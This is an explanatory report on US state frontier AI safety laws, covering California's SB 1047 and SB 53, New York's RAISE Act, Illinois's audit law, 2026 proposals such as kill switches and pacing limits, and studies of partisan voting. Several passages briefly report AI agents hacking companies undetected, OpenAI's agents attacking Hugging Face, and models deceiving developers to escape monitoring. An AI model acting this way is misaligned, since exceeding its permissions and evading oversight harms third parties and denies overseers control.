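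In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer cite an analysis of Colorado's 2024 law that predicted over 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output in the technology sector. They also put the legal fees for a simple change to a startup's privacy policy at $6,000 or more. Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

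These numbers are weak evidence about frontier safety laws. The Colorado figures are a forecast, and Colorado narrowed the law in 2026. Colorado's law was also a high-risk AI law, a type that covers ordinary employers, lenders and landlords. A frontier law applies to a few companies that already employ many lawyers, so its costs should be much smaller and fall on different people.

However, SB 53 has been less clear and less stable than its supporters promised. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether the law required a report even on the attack on Hugging Face. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, she proposed a bill to rewrite it. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the new bills, her bill would cut the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and define large developers by research spending instead of revenue. Companies that had planned around SB 53 would have to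 revise their plans. Frequent revision may be sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it removes much of the certainty that was supposed to keep the cost of regulation low.

### CalCompute

CalCompute is the only part of SB 53 that offers innovators something new. It would be a large public cluster of connected computers that startups and researchers could use for AI work. Few of them can afford such machines. Wiener called the plan industrial policy, and Brookings interprets it as an attempt to spread access beyond the largest companies.

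Senator Scott Wiener's release said that California's SB 53 "establishes a public cloud compute cluster", but Governor Newsom's signing release describes only a consortium, housed in a state agency, that will develop a framework for creating one. The law therefore sets up a planning group and buys no computers. Newsom's release lists the consortium under the heading "Innovation" without giving a budget, size or opening date.

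The statute's CalCompute provisions, including those for planning, take effect only if the legislature appropriates funds for them. It is unclear whether it has done so. Newsom reviewed his AI record at length in his September 2026 executive order but did not mention CalCompute.

SB 53's plan for a computing cluster, CalCompute, may have made the bill easier to support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that in July 2025 CalCompute came first in the bill's official subject line, ahead of foundation models and whistleblowers. But even a working cluster would not prove that safety rules help innovation, because California could build one without regulating anyone.

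### Innovation as a reason to reject rules

Opponents of regulation also appeal to innovation. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom warned that SB 1047 risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with much of Wiener's case, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a state-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

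Newsom opened that message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which he treated as a reason for caution. The 2025 signing release repeated the figure as a sign of the state's dominance in AI. The 2026 executive order also included it, and there Newsom said California's laws had proved that regulation and growth are compatible.

The number doesn't support that conclusion. It was the same before California had any frontier safety law, and it measures where companies are based, not how much they innovate. The other statistics in the signing release don't support the conclusion either. California's 15.7% share of American AI job postings, for example, is from 2024, before the law was signed. Such figures show that the industry is strong enough to bear some regulation, but not how the regulation affected it.

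Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, focused on startups when he vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025. In his veto message, which Engine quotes, he wrote that the bill's "rigid framework" would be especially hard on small firms without large legal compliance departments. This objection applies less to SB 53, whose thresholds exclude most small firms.

Montana went further and wrote the pro-innovation case into law with the Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte, also a Republican, signed in April 2025. The act recognises a right to own and use technological tools, including computing power. Any state restriction on that right must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. This wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws that limit basic rights. Legislators in New Hampshire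 and Idaho also introduced measures to protect computing or limit AI rules.

A frontier safety law like California's, which requires developers to explain their precautions, might survive Montana's test, since preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest. But the government would still have to show that each duty was necessary, which would be hard for a law that defines danger by the size of a training run.

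Frazier and Thierer argue more broadly that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws already deal with harmful algorithms, and that every new mandate keeps some products from being built. But their examples are rules on hiring, pricing and chatbots. They do not discuss SB 53, and consumer law was not designed to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

By 2026 some opponents had shifted their emphasis to affordability. In April the California Chamber of Commerce put five AI proposals on a list of bills that it said would raise the cost of living, and it described AI tools as "cost-effective" (CalChamber, 2026). This argument is aimed at voters who may not care whether the technology industry thrives.

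### How the language changed in 2026

Supporters also changed their emphasis, mainly in response to events. MLex (2026) reported that in August Senator Jerry McNerney promoted a bill on independent safety assessments by arguing that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do the job. Newsom signed it in September. His executive order, which followed on 18 September, still presented safety and innovation as compatible but added several warnings. He wrote that people had apparently tried to use AI to create biological weapons, and that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also cited company leaders who wanted the industry to slow down and invited stricter rules.

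Newsom ordered officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, an idea from a bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). When the resulting proposals for mandatory standards and shutdown powers appeared in November, a senior official called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The governor's office had used similar language for a disclosure law in 2025 and was now applying it to a plan to let the state switch off AI models.

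Legislators turned many of these ideas into bills on 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 in several ways:

- developers would assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it;
- evaluators assigned by the state would work inside large developers;
- developers would report critical incidents within 24 hours, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk;
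- the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would directly slow the development of more capable models. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main limits, which would start on 1 April 2027 for companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research. One caps the share of computing power a company may devote to that research. The other makes a company wait before using a new model to help develop its successors. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank.

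Suppose the legislature chose a 40% cap and a 90-day wait. A company could use at most 40% of its computing power for frontier research. If it finished a model on 1 May, it could sell access to customers immediately but could not use the model for AI research until 30 July.

Becker's staff still used pro-innovation language, describing the bill in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* as ensuring that safety "keeps pace with innovation". Becker argued that nobody wins the AI race by building a system that people can neither understand nor control. Others were blunter about slowing AI down. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported "speed limits" for AI. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, support it because it could slow development, at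 best by about a year. They fear that companies will avoid the limits by doing research with models trained on fewer than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts.

According to Mowshowitz, a third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of that day's package of bills.

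Of the four older arguments, Bauer-Kahan has kept the promise to spare companies that lack the resources to comply, but dropped the idea that lawmakers should mainly write existing practice into law. She argues that public accountability cannot depend on companies' willingness to share information. Supporters of SB 27 have a new version of the existing-practice argument, in which the law follows what industry leaders ask for. Lifland and colleagues note, for instance, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed a waiting period like the one in the bill.

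Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, thinks SB 27 would have been well outside the range of acceptable proposals a year earlier. He attributes the change to events, and the record supports that explanation better than one based on clever wording. Wiener described SB 1047 as friendly to innovation and as a summary of existing commitments, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 was presented in much the same way but required less, and Newsom signed it. In 2026, after a summer of serious incidents, sponsors proposed far stricter rules and offered industry less reassurance.

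A single legislator can introduce a bill, so the December proposals show what sponsors are now willing to attempt, but not what a majority will accept. Any that pass will go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra rather than Newsom. Becerra takes office in January and has pledged to move quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

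## What changed between the first drafts and the enacted laws?

California and New York each passed a bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, and New York repealed its ban about three months after enacting it. Both states ended up requiring companies to describe how they handle such risks. Illinois built on California's final text and added a yearly audit, which the other two states had considered and dropped.

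### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's first frontier bill had already become less strict by the time it passed. The law firm Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes an early draft centered on a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it reasonably believed that its model neither had nor came close to having a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), instead required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk.

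It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, along with some fine-tuned versions of them. Before training began, the developer had to:

- protect the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control;
- write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.

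The developer then had to test the model and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it only for training, testing and legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General.

SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power. If a customer bought enough to train a covered model, the company would have had to identify the customer, record how the customer paid, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to cut off access. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds for covered models.

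The Attorney General could sue for damages and for court orders, which might have stopped a release before any harm occurred. The largest fines, 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### What the expert working group recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study of how to regulate frontier models. Their group circulated a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. It takes no position on any bill, but Wiener based much of SB 53 on it.

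The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify": developers know the most about their models, so the state should make them share that knowledge and let outsiders check it. The group cited an index of 14 major developers, which averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. It also pointed to tobacco and oil companies, which kept damaging research to themselves, though it did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

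SB 53 adopted some of the recommendations more fully than others:

| The working group's advice | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose safety practices, security practices and tests before release | Adopted, largely in summary form |
| Seek more openness about training data and how people use the models | Left out; a separate 2024 law covers training data |
| Expand outside risk assessment and protect the researchers who do it | Developers must say how far outside evaluators took part |
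| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Adopted for certain employees |
| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow set of harms | Adopted |
| Avoid generic thresholds based on company size, and do not use training compute alone | Combined a compute threshold with a revenue threshold |
| Make sure thresholds can change as the technology does | A state department recommends changes to the legislature each year |

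The revenue threshold is the clearest change. Trade groups that opposed SB 53 quoted the working group's warning that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. But the working group also wrote that an exemption based on revenue or staff numbers may be appropriate if the aim is to protect startups. Legislators gave that aim as their reason for adding the threshold.

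The group's discussion of outside assessment focused especially on independent researchers, who often risk a ban or a lawsuit because companies' terms of service forbid safety testing. It discussed a safe harbour, or legal protection, for this research. California's legislators instead drafted a clause requiring developers to hire a firm to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The legislators later removed this clause, leaving SB 53 with neither an audit requirement nor a safe harbour.

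### SB 53 between July and September 2025

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure requirements after the working group issued its report.

In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter. According to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), the amendments required developers to publish the capability levels they treated as dangerous and to report imminent threats within 24 hours. They also required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the stricter bill 9 to 0.

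The committee's analysts cited New York's RAISE Act as a precedent for the audits, but they linked to an early version. New York's legislature appears to have removed the audit requirement before passing the act in June. California's clause may therefore have been based partly on a requirement that New York had already dropped.

Over the summer Wiener negotiated with the governor's office and other interested parties. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 5 September version, lists thirteen amendments. They included these:

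- removing the audits;
- raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- sending assessments of risk from internal use to the state in confidence, instead of publishing them;
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
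- taking away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers.

The bill lost that last power three days after the 2 September version. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of that version, the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, had presented the power as a way of carrying out the working group's advice.

Other changes made the bill stricter. The July version exempted developers below the revenue threshold from its disclosure duties, but the final version required them to publish a basic report and report incidents. The casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk also fell from more than 100 people to more than 50.

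### New York's three versions

The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York Legislature's *A. 6453*, borrowed heavily from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed. It likewise barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, required a yearly audit, extended whistleblower protection to contractors, and tied fines to computing costs. Like SB 1047, it required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others "to replicate the testing procedure". It went further than SB 1047 by covering distilled models, smaller models that a developer trains with the help of a larger one.

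Legislators weakened the bill before passing it in June 2025. A later print, the New York Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, has no section on employees and appears to omit the audit. It also replaces the percentage-based fines with fixed maximums of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* confirms that the ban on release remained.

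Governor Hochul would sign only if the legislature later replaced the text. She and legislative leaders used SB 53 as the framework for the new version, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. The resulting chapter amendment, which the New York State Senate publishes, repeals the entire original article.

The new text omits the bar on release. A large developer must describe in detail how it reduces catastrophic risks and how it reviews those measures when deciding whether to release a model, but the company makes that decision. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

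The test for who has the heavier duties also changed, from spending to revenue. Suppose a laboratory has raised billions from investors and spent $300 million on computing power to train frontier models, but has nothing to sell yet. It would have had every duty under the original bill, but under the amended act it has only the lighter ones until its revenue passes $500 million.

The amendments to New York's bill also added some oversight. The original bill relied on the Attorney General alone, while the amended act creates an office to run the law and write regulations, and requires large developers to register and pay for the office. The act keeps the original 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

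### How Illinois kept its audit

Before SB 315, Illinois legislators were already considering a bill with annual third-party audits, as the California working group noted in June 2025. SB 315 combined such audits with definitions taken almost word for word from California's law.

The audit may have been easier to accept because it does not start until 2028. California's committee had also used a delayed start in July 2025, with a longer delay. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its act only if that standard includes comparable audits.

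Illinois's law leaves out the rest of SB 1047, including the bar on release, the required shutdown capability and the duties for companies that rent out computing power.

### Clauses dropped and kept

| Clause | Bills that contained it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047; RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 | Dropped |
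| Duties on companies that rent out computing power | SB 1047 | Dropped |
| Fines set as a share of computing cost | SB 1047; RAISE as introduced | Dropped; California and New York set fixed maximums |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | SB 1047; RAISE as introduced; SB 53 in July 2025 | Dropped; California and Illinois protect certain employees, and New York's act protects none |
| State power to change by regulation which developers or models are covered | SB 1047; SB 53 in July 2025 | Dropped; California's legislature receives yearly recommendations |
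| Duty to report stolen model weights when nobody is hurt | SB 53 in July 2025; SB 1047 and RAISE as introduced, if the theft raised the risk of disaster | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audit | SB 1047; RAISE as introduced; SB 53 in July 2025; SB 315 | Kept only in Illinois |
| Published safety plan | All four bills | Kept |
| Incident reports to the state | All four bills | Kept, with a narrower definition |
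| Ban on misleading statements about safety | All four bills | Kept, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Planning for CalCompute | SB 1047; SB 53 | Kept in California |

### From prohibition to disclosure

California's bills gradually shifted from banning the release of risky models to requiring disclosure about risk. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let a developer release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if it published its reasons. The enacted law requires only summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results, and a general account of how it uses such assessments when deciding whether to release a model.

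SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down. The July version of SB 53 only required them to say whether they could, and the enacted version does not list shutdown among the topics a safety framework must cover.

The fall in fines is easiest to see with an example. Suppose a company has trained one frontier model, using $400 million of computing power:

| Version | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
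|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $40 million | $120 million |
| RAISE as introduced | $20 million | $60 million |
| RAISE as passed | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE as amended | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | $1 million |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change. SB 1047's percentage fines required harm or an imminent threat, while under SB 53 a company can owe $1 million for failing to publish a document. Still, $1 million is a small cost for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model.

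### How the wording spread

New York's first draft followed California's SB 1047, and much of that text stayed in New York's bill for more than a year after Newsom vetoed the original. After he signed SB 53, New York based its bill on that law instead. Illinois then used the same definitions.

Some of the clauses New York copied from California were only months old. By 5 September 2025, California's legislators had added an exemption for losses in the value of a company's shares, so that a stock market fall would not count as catastrophic damage. New York's amended act includes the same exemption in a separate section.

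New York and Illinois also copied two limits that California had added to its definition of a critical safety incident in a late compromise. In July 2025, SB 53 would have required developers to report any theft of model weights, and any case outside testing in which a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring. By September, theft counted only if it led to death or injury, and deception only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

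That compromise probably mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack would have been more likely to qualify under that wording than under SB 53, though officials would still have had to decide whether it increased that risk.

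### Did the concessions buy passage?

California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's passed the RAISE Act with its bar on release, so the later cuts were not needed to win a majority. At most, they helped secure a governor's signature.

In New York, the changes clearly helped win the governor's signature, because Hochul made the new text a condition of signing. The evidence from California is weaker but still good. The governor there vetoed one of Senator Scott Wiener's bills and signed a milder one a year later. Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsoring organisation, said at a hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Wiener described the result as "very light touch".

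Newsom may not have needed every concession. In his veto message, he objected to rules based on a model's size and called for a stronger basis in evidence, but he did not single out audits or whistleblower protection for contractors. The working group also gave him some of that evidence, reporting that signs of weapons-related risk had grown even between its March draft and its June report. He might have signed a stronger bill in 2025 on that evidence alone.

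Critics of the concessions can point to the committee votes. The committee passed the version with audits 9 to 0, and in September it passed the version without them 12 to 1. The cuts may have won a few more votes, but the bill already had enough to pass the committee. Even after the cuts, the main trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for a right to cure of at least 60 days.

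The critics' best evidence is Illinois, where Governor Pritzker signed a law requiring audits. But by the time he signed it in July 2026, large developers already had to meet California's requirements and prepare for New York's, so much of what Illinois required was no longer new. California is also home to far more of the leading AI companies, which gave Newsom more reason to worry about driving them away. And the Illinois law shows only that a governor would accept audits, while no governor has yet accepted a lasting bar on release. Newsom vetoed one, and Hochul signed one only on condition that legislators replace it.

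Newsom's later decisions suggest that timing mattered a great deal. By November 2026, after a summer of serious incidents, he had signed a bill on independent safety assessments and proposed emergency shutdown powers, but these decisions are weak evidence of what he would have signed a year earlier.

SB 53 could probably have kept a delayed audit requirement, since the cost was years away and the committee had accepted it without a dissenting vote. The ban on dangerous releases probably could not have survived in either state in 2025. Losing it mattered more in principle, because it could have given a court grounds to stop such a release. In practice, narrowing the definition of an incident may have harmed the public more so far, because it may have left officials more dependent on voluntary disclosure during the incidents of 2026. The change saved companies little work, since an initial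 report needs only a few basic facts.

The three states show that a governor can accept an audit requirement and that a legislature can pass a bar on release, but they cannot show which concession changed a governor's mind, because each bill changed in many ways at once. The cases are also not independent, since each state copied from the others and all three governors are Democrats. Massachusetts may offer a cleaner comparison, because the two versions of its economic development bill differ on only one frontier AI requirement, which is independent testing.

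## When do Republicans and Democrats vote together on AI bills?

Republicans and Democrats in state legislatures usually vote together on AI bills that call for disclosure, promote the industry or deal with a harm both parties already condemn, such as sexual deepfakes. They are more likely to split when a bill concerns racial bias or gives government more power over private companies. The two main studies use votes and survey answers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and neither covers a frontier safety law.

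### How far apart the parties vote

The most detailed study of the votes is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024). They started with 181 AI bills that NCSL listed for 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and found 32 roll calls, mainly on final passage. The article's text gives the number of individual votes as over 1,700, but its main table uses 3,003, of which 1,710 were on consumer-protection bills.

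The researchers gave each roll call a party-unity score, which is high when each party votes as a bloc against the other. Suppose 36 of 40 Democrats vote yes and 4 vote no, while 12 of 30 Republicans vote yes and 18 vote no:

- **Democrats:** 90% yes minus 10% no gives a margin of +80 points.
- **Republicans:** 40% yes minus 60% no gives a margin of −20 points.
- **Score:** The margins are 100 points apart, and half of that is 50 points, or 0.5.

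The score equals the gap between the 90% of Democrats and the 40% of Republicans who voted yes. A unanimous vote scores 0 and a strict party-line vote scores 1. The formula in the article ignores whether each margin is positive or negative, so it would also give a party-line vote a score of 0. This is probably a printing error, since the article uses the score to show how differently the parties vote.

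The earliest AI votes divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by the last year of the data, the average AI vote divided them more. Parinandi and colleagues estimate that the party-division score rose about 0.08 a year faster for AI votes than for other votes. The result only just meets the p < 0.05 standard for significance, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong slightly less than one time in twenty.

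The rise may partly reflect a change in the bills. Consumer protection bills, the ones on which the parties differ, made up half of those the researchers list from 2019 and six of the seven from 2022.

Two readers sorted the bills by hand, counting a bill as consumer protection if it aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI, ban illegal discrimination or promote equal opportunity. The rest mostly promoted the AI industry or economic growth. Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes on consumer-protection bills (p < 0.05). More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes on these bills, even after controlling for party. On the other bills, there was no significant difference between the parties.

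The model predicts that most members of both parties vote yes, with a 16-point gap between Democrats (99.8%) and Republicans (84%). But these bills had all reached a floor vote, and leaders rarely schedule a vote they expect to lose. The data exclude bills that divided legislators badly enough to die in committee.

The sample is also lopsided. Of the 18 consumer-protection bills on the researchers' list, 17 came from states with Democratic legislatures and one came from Idaho. The finding is therefore evidence of how Republicans in the minority respond to Democrats' bills, but it is little help in predicting how Democrats would respond to a consumer-protection bill in a state that Republicans run.

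### What legislators told researchers

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of legislators with case studies of bills that passed. The survey went by email to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied over the following weeks.

Republicans and Democrats agreed that AI was risky and that states should not wait to regulate it. About 65% said it was better to start regulating now, with no significant difference between the parties (p = 0.43), and 96% supported careful management of AI. The parties also gave similar levels of support to public funding for AI research and to requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products. The risk assessment requirement, which resembles a duty in the later frontier laws, had 45% support overall.

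They disagreed about how government should regulate, and about some uses of AI:

| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| they would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| they prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| they prefer less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |
| they prefer industry self-regulation | 0% | 8% |
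| risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Support for building the government's own AI expertise was about 31 points lower among Republicans (p = 0.002). This gap matters for laws like New York's, which creates a new office to oversee developers.

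Republicans in the survey were also somewhat more likely than Democrats to say that regulation would stifle innovation, the argument that sponsors of frontier laws try to answer, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.09). If the parties really differed so little on this point, reassurance about innovation could have done only a limited amount to win over Republicans in particular.

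Republicans gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies (p < 0.001). Democrats preferred to hear from academics, the federal government and international bodies. Both parties, however, ranked academics second on average among seven groups to listen to on the ethical and social effects of AI.

These figures are rough. Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. About 43 of them were Democrats, so a figure such as 67% for Democrats could be off by about 15 points from sampling error alone. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators. Nobody replied from Texas, New Jersey, Delaware, Indiana, Nevada or California, which later passed the first frontier AI law. Sampling error could explain the narrower gaps between the parties, but not the widest ones, such as those over police use and formal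 regulation.

### Four things that make an AI bill partisan

Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI began without a fixed place in party politics and that four "partisan triggers" can give it one:

- **The problem:** Legislators can agree that a system is too secretive, but they fall back on party positions if the problem is racial injustice.
- **The policy tool:** A duty to notify people attracts more Republicans than formal regulation or a larger government agency does.
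- **The participants:** Civil rights groups facing established business associations produce a familiar party fight, while academics can appeal to both sides.
- **The policy area:** A bill about policing or insurance inherits the existing party conflict over policing or insurance.

A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and customary arguments around an area such as education or criminal justice. AI touches many such areas, so a sponsor can often choose which one to put a bill in, a practice called "subsystem shopping". A sponsor who wants to limit facial recognition could present it as a matter of policing, where the parties already have fixed positions, or as a matter of privacy in schools, where they may not.

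The researchers tested this on bills that became law between 2019 and 2022. They found 19 AI measures, most of which set up study groups or encouraged innovation, and chose four cases, covering five bills, from those that imposed rules:

| Bill | Problem | Requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | secret software used in bail decisions | open the software's records to the public | unanimous |
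| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | AI that reviews video job interviews | tell applicants and get their consent | support from both parties |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | racial bias in AI hiring | report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires | a small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | discrimination in insurance pricing | insurers test their own systems and report | party-line |
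| Colorado SB 113 (2022) | facial recognition by police and schools | pause purchases, set interim rules and study the subject | Republicans divided |

The two Illinois bills are useful to compare because they covered the same subject in the same state. In 2019 a Republican representative, Davidsmeyer, supported a bill that required notifying applicants, calling it "a good, you know, personal protection bill". The 2021 bill called for companies to provide data on race. Another Republican, Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water" because it required no application, fee or certificate, but some Republicans still thought it would burden small businesses too much.

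Colorado's insurance bill faced well-organised opposition from industry. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for large exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the state's facial recognition bill, and only the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, spoke against it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

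The Colorado bills also show that a mild requirement is not enough to win Republican votes. The insurance law passed on party lines, even though Jacobson and colleagues describe it as self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement. The facial recognition bill imposed a real restriction and drew more Republican support. The problem each bill addressed and who opposed it seem to have mattered more than how strict the bill was.

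Whether a bill restricted government or private companies could explain these votes about as well. The Idaho and facial recognition bills limited what government could do, which many conservatives favor for other reasons, while the insurance bill regulated private companies. Illinois's 2019 law also regulated private employers and still won support from both parties, but it required very little of them.

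The five bills differed in so many ways that the study cannot show which trigger had the most effect. All five also became law, so the study cannot show how often party conflict killed a bill. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present their cases as evidence of how partisanship works in bills that succeed.

### How an Idaho bill about bias became a bill about transparency

Idaho's HB 118 dealt with pretrial risk assessment software, which helps judges decide whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Its sponsor, Representative Chaney, was a Republican in a Republican-dominated legislature. His first version of the bill required proof that the software was free of bias.

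Supporters told a House committee in February 2019 that such software could let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen denied that the software was racially biased. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defense lawyers, also opposed the bill. He argued that the existing bail system was already unfair to poor defendants and that the bill would obstruct a reform in order to prevent "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms.

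Chaney and his allies then changed their argument. Chaney said the main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, called transparency the "most important piece of this bill" and said academics could work on bias later. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to Jacobson and colleagues, this example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it moved the subject from bail to government's use of AI in general.

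The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney agreed to amend it, and the new version dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. It also opened all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

The content of the Idaho bill changed along with the argument for it. Opponents of the bias requirement got it removed, so their votes for the amended bill are not evidence that the new framing persuaded them to accept the original. Parinandi and colleagues miss this change when they describe Idaho as having prohibited algorithmic bias in bail decisions.

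Commercial interest also helped. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which risk assessment software makes easier. Clayton helped draft the bill, and his group later featured Chaney on its website. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that Republicans who listen to business may support regulation if an established industry feels threatened by AI.

Idaho required more disclosure of trade secrets than the frontier laws, which let developers redact them. Its Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously for the requirement, although it applied to tools used by courts and not to a private company's whole business.

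### Which states pass AI laws

Party may also affect which states pass AI laws in the first place. Parinandi and colleagues tested 15 factors that might affect a state's chance of passing an AI law in a given year. One model drops a state from the data after its first AI law, and the other lets it pass several. These are the main results:

| Factor | First AI law only | All AI laws | Significance |
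|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment one point higher | −1.04 | −0.93 | p < 0.05 |
| US inflation one point higher | −2.51 | −1.31 | p < 0.01 |
| Democrats control the state government | 2.19 | 1.79 | p < 0.10 only |

A negative coefficient means the factor goes with fewer laws. For example, if a state has a 20% chance of passing its first AI law this year, its odds are 0.25. A coefficient of −1.04 for unemployment multiplies those odds by about 0.35, so one extra percentage point of unemployment would cut the chance to about 8%.

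The researchers suggest that lawmakers avoid AI in hard times because voters see it as a threat to jobs. But legislators voting on AI bills were, if anything, more likely to vote yes when the economy was weak. If the explanation is right, this avoidance must therefore affect which bills reach a vote rather than how members vote on them.

The inflation result is weaker than its significance level suggests. The analysis uses the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it cannot explain why one state acted and another did not. The result may reflect anything else that changed from year to year. Unemployment varies by state, but it peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short.

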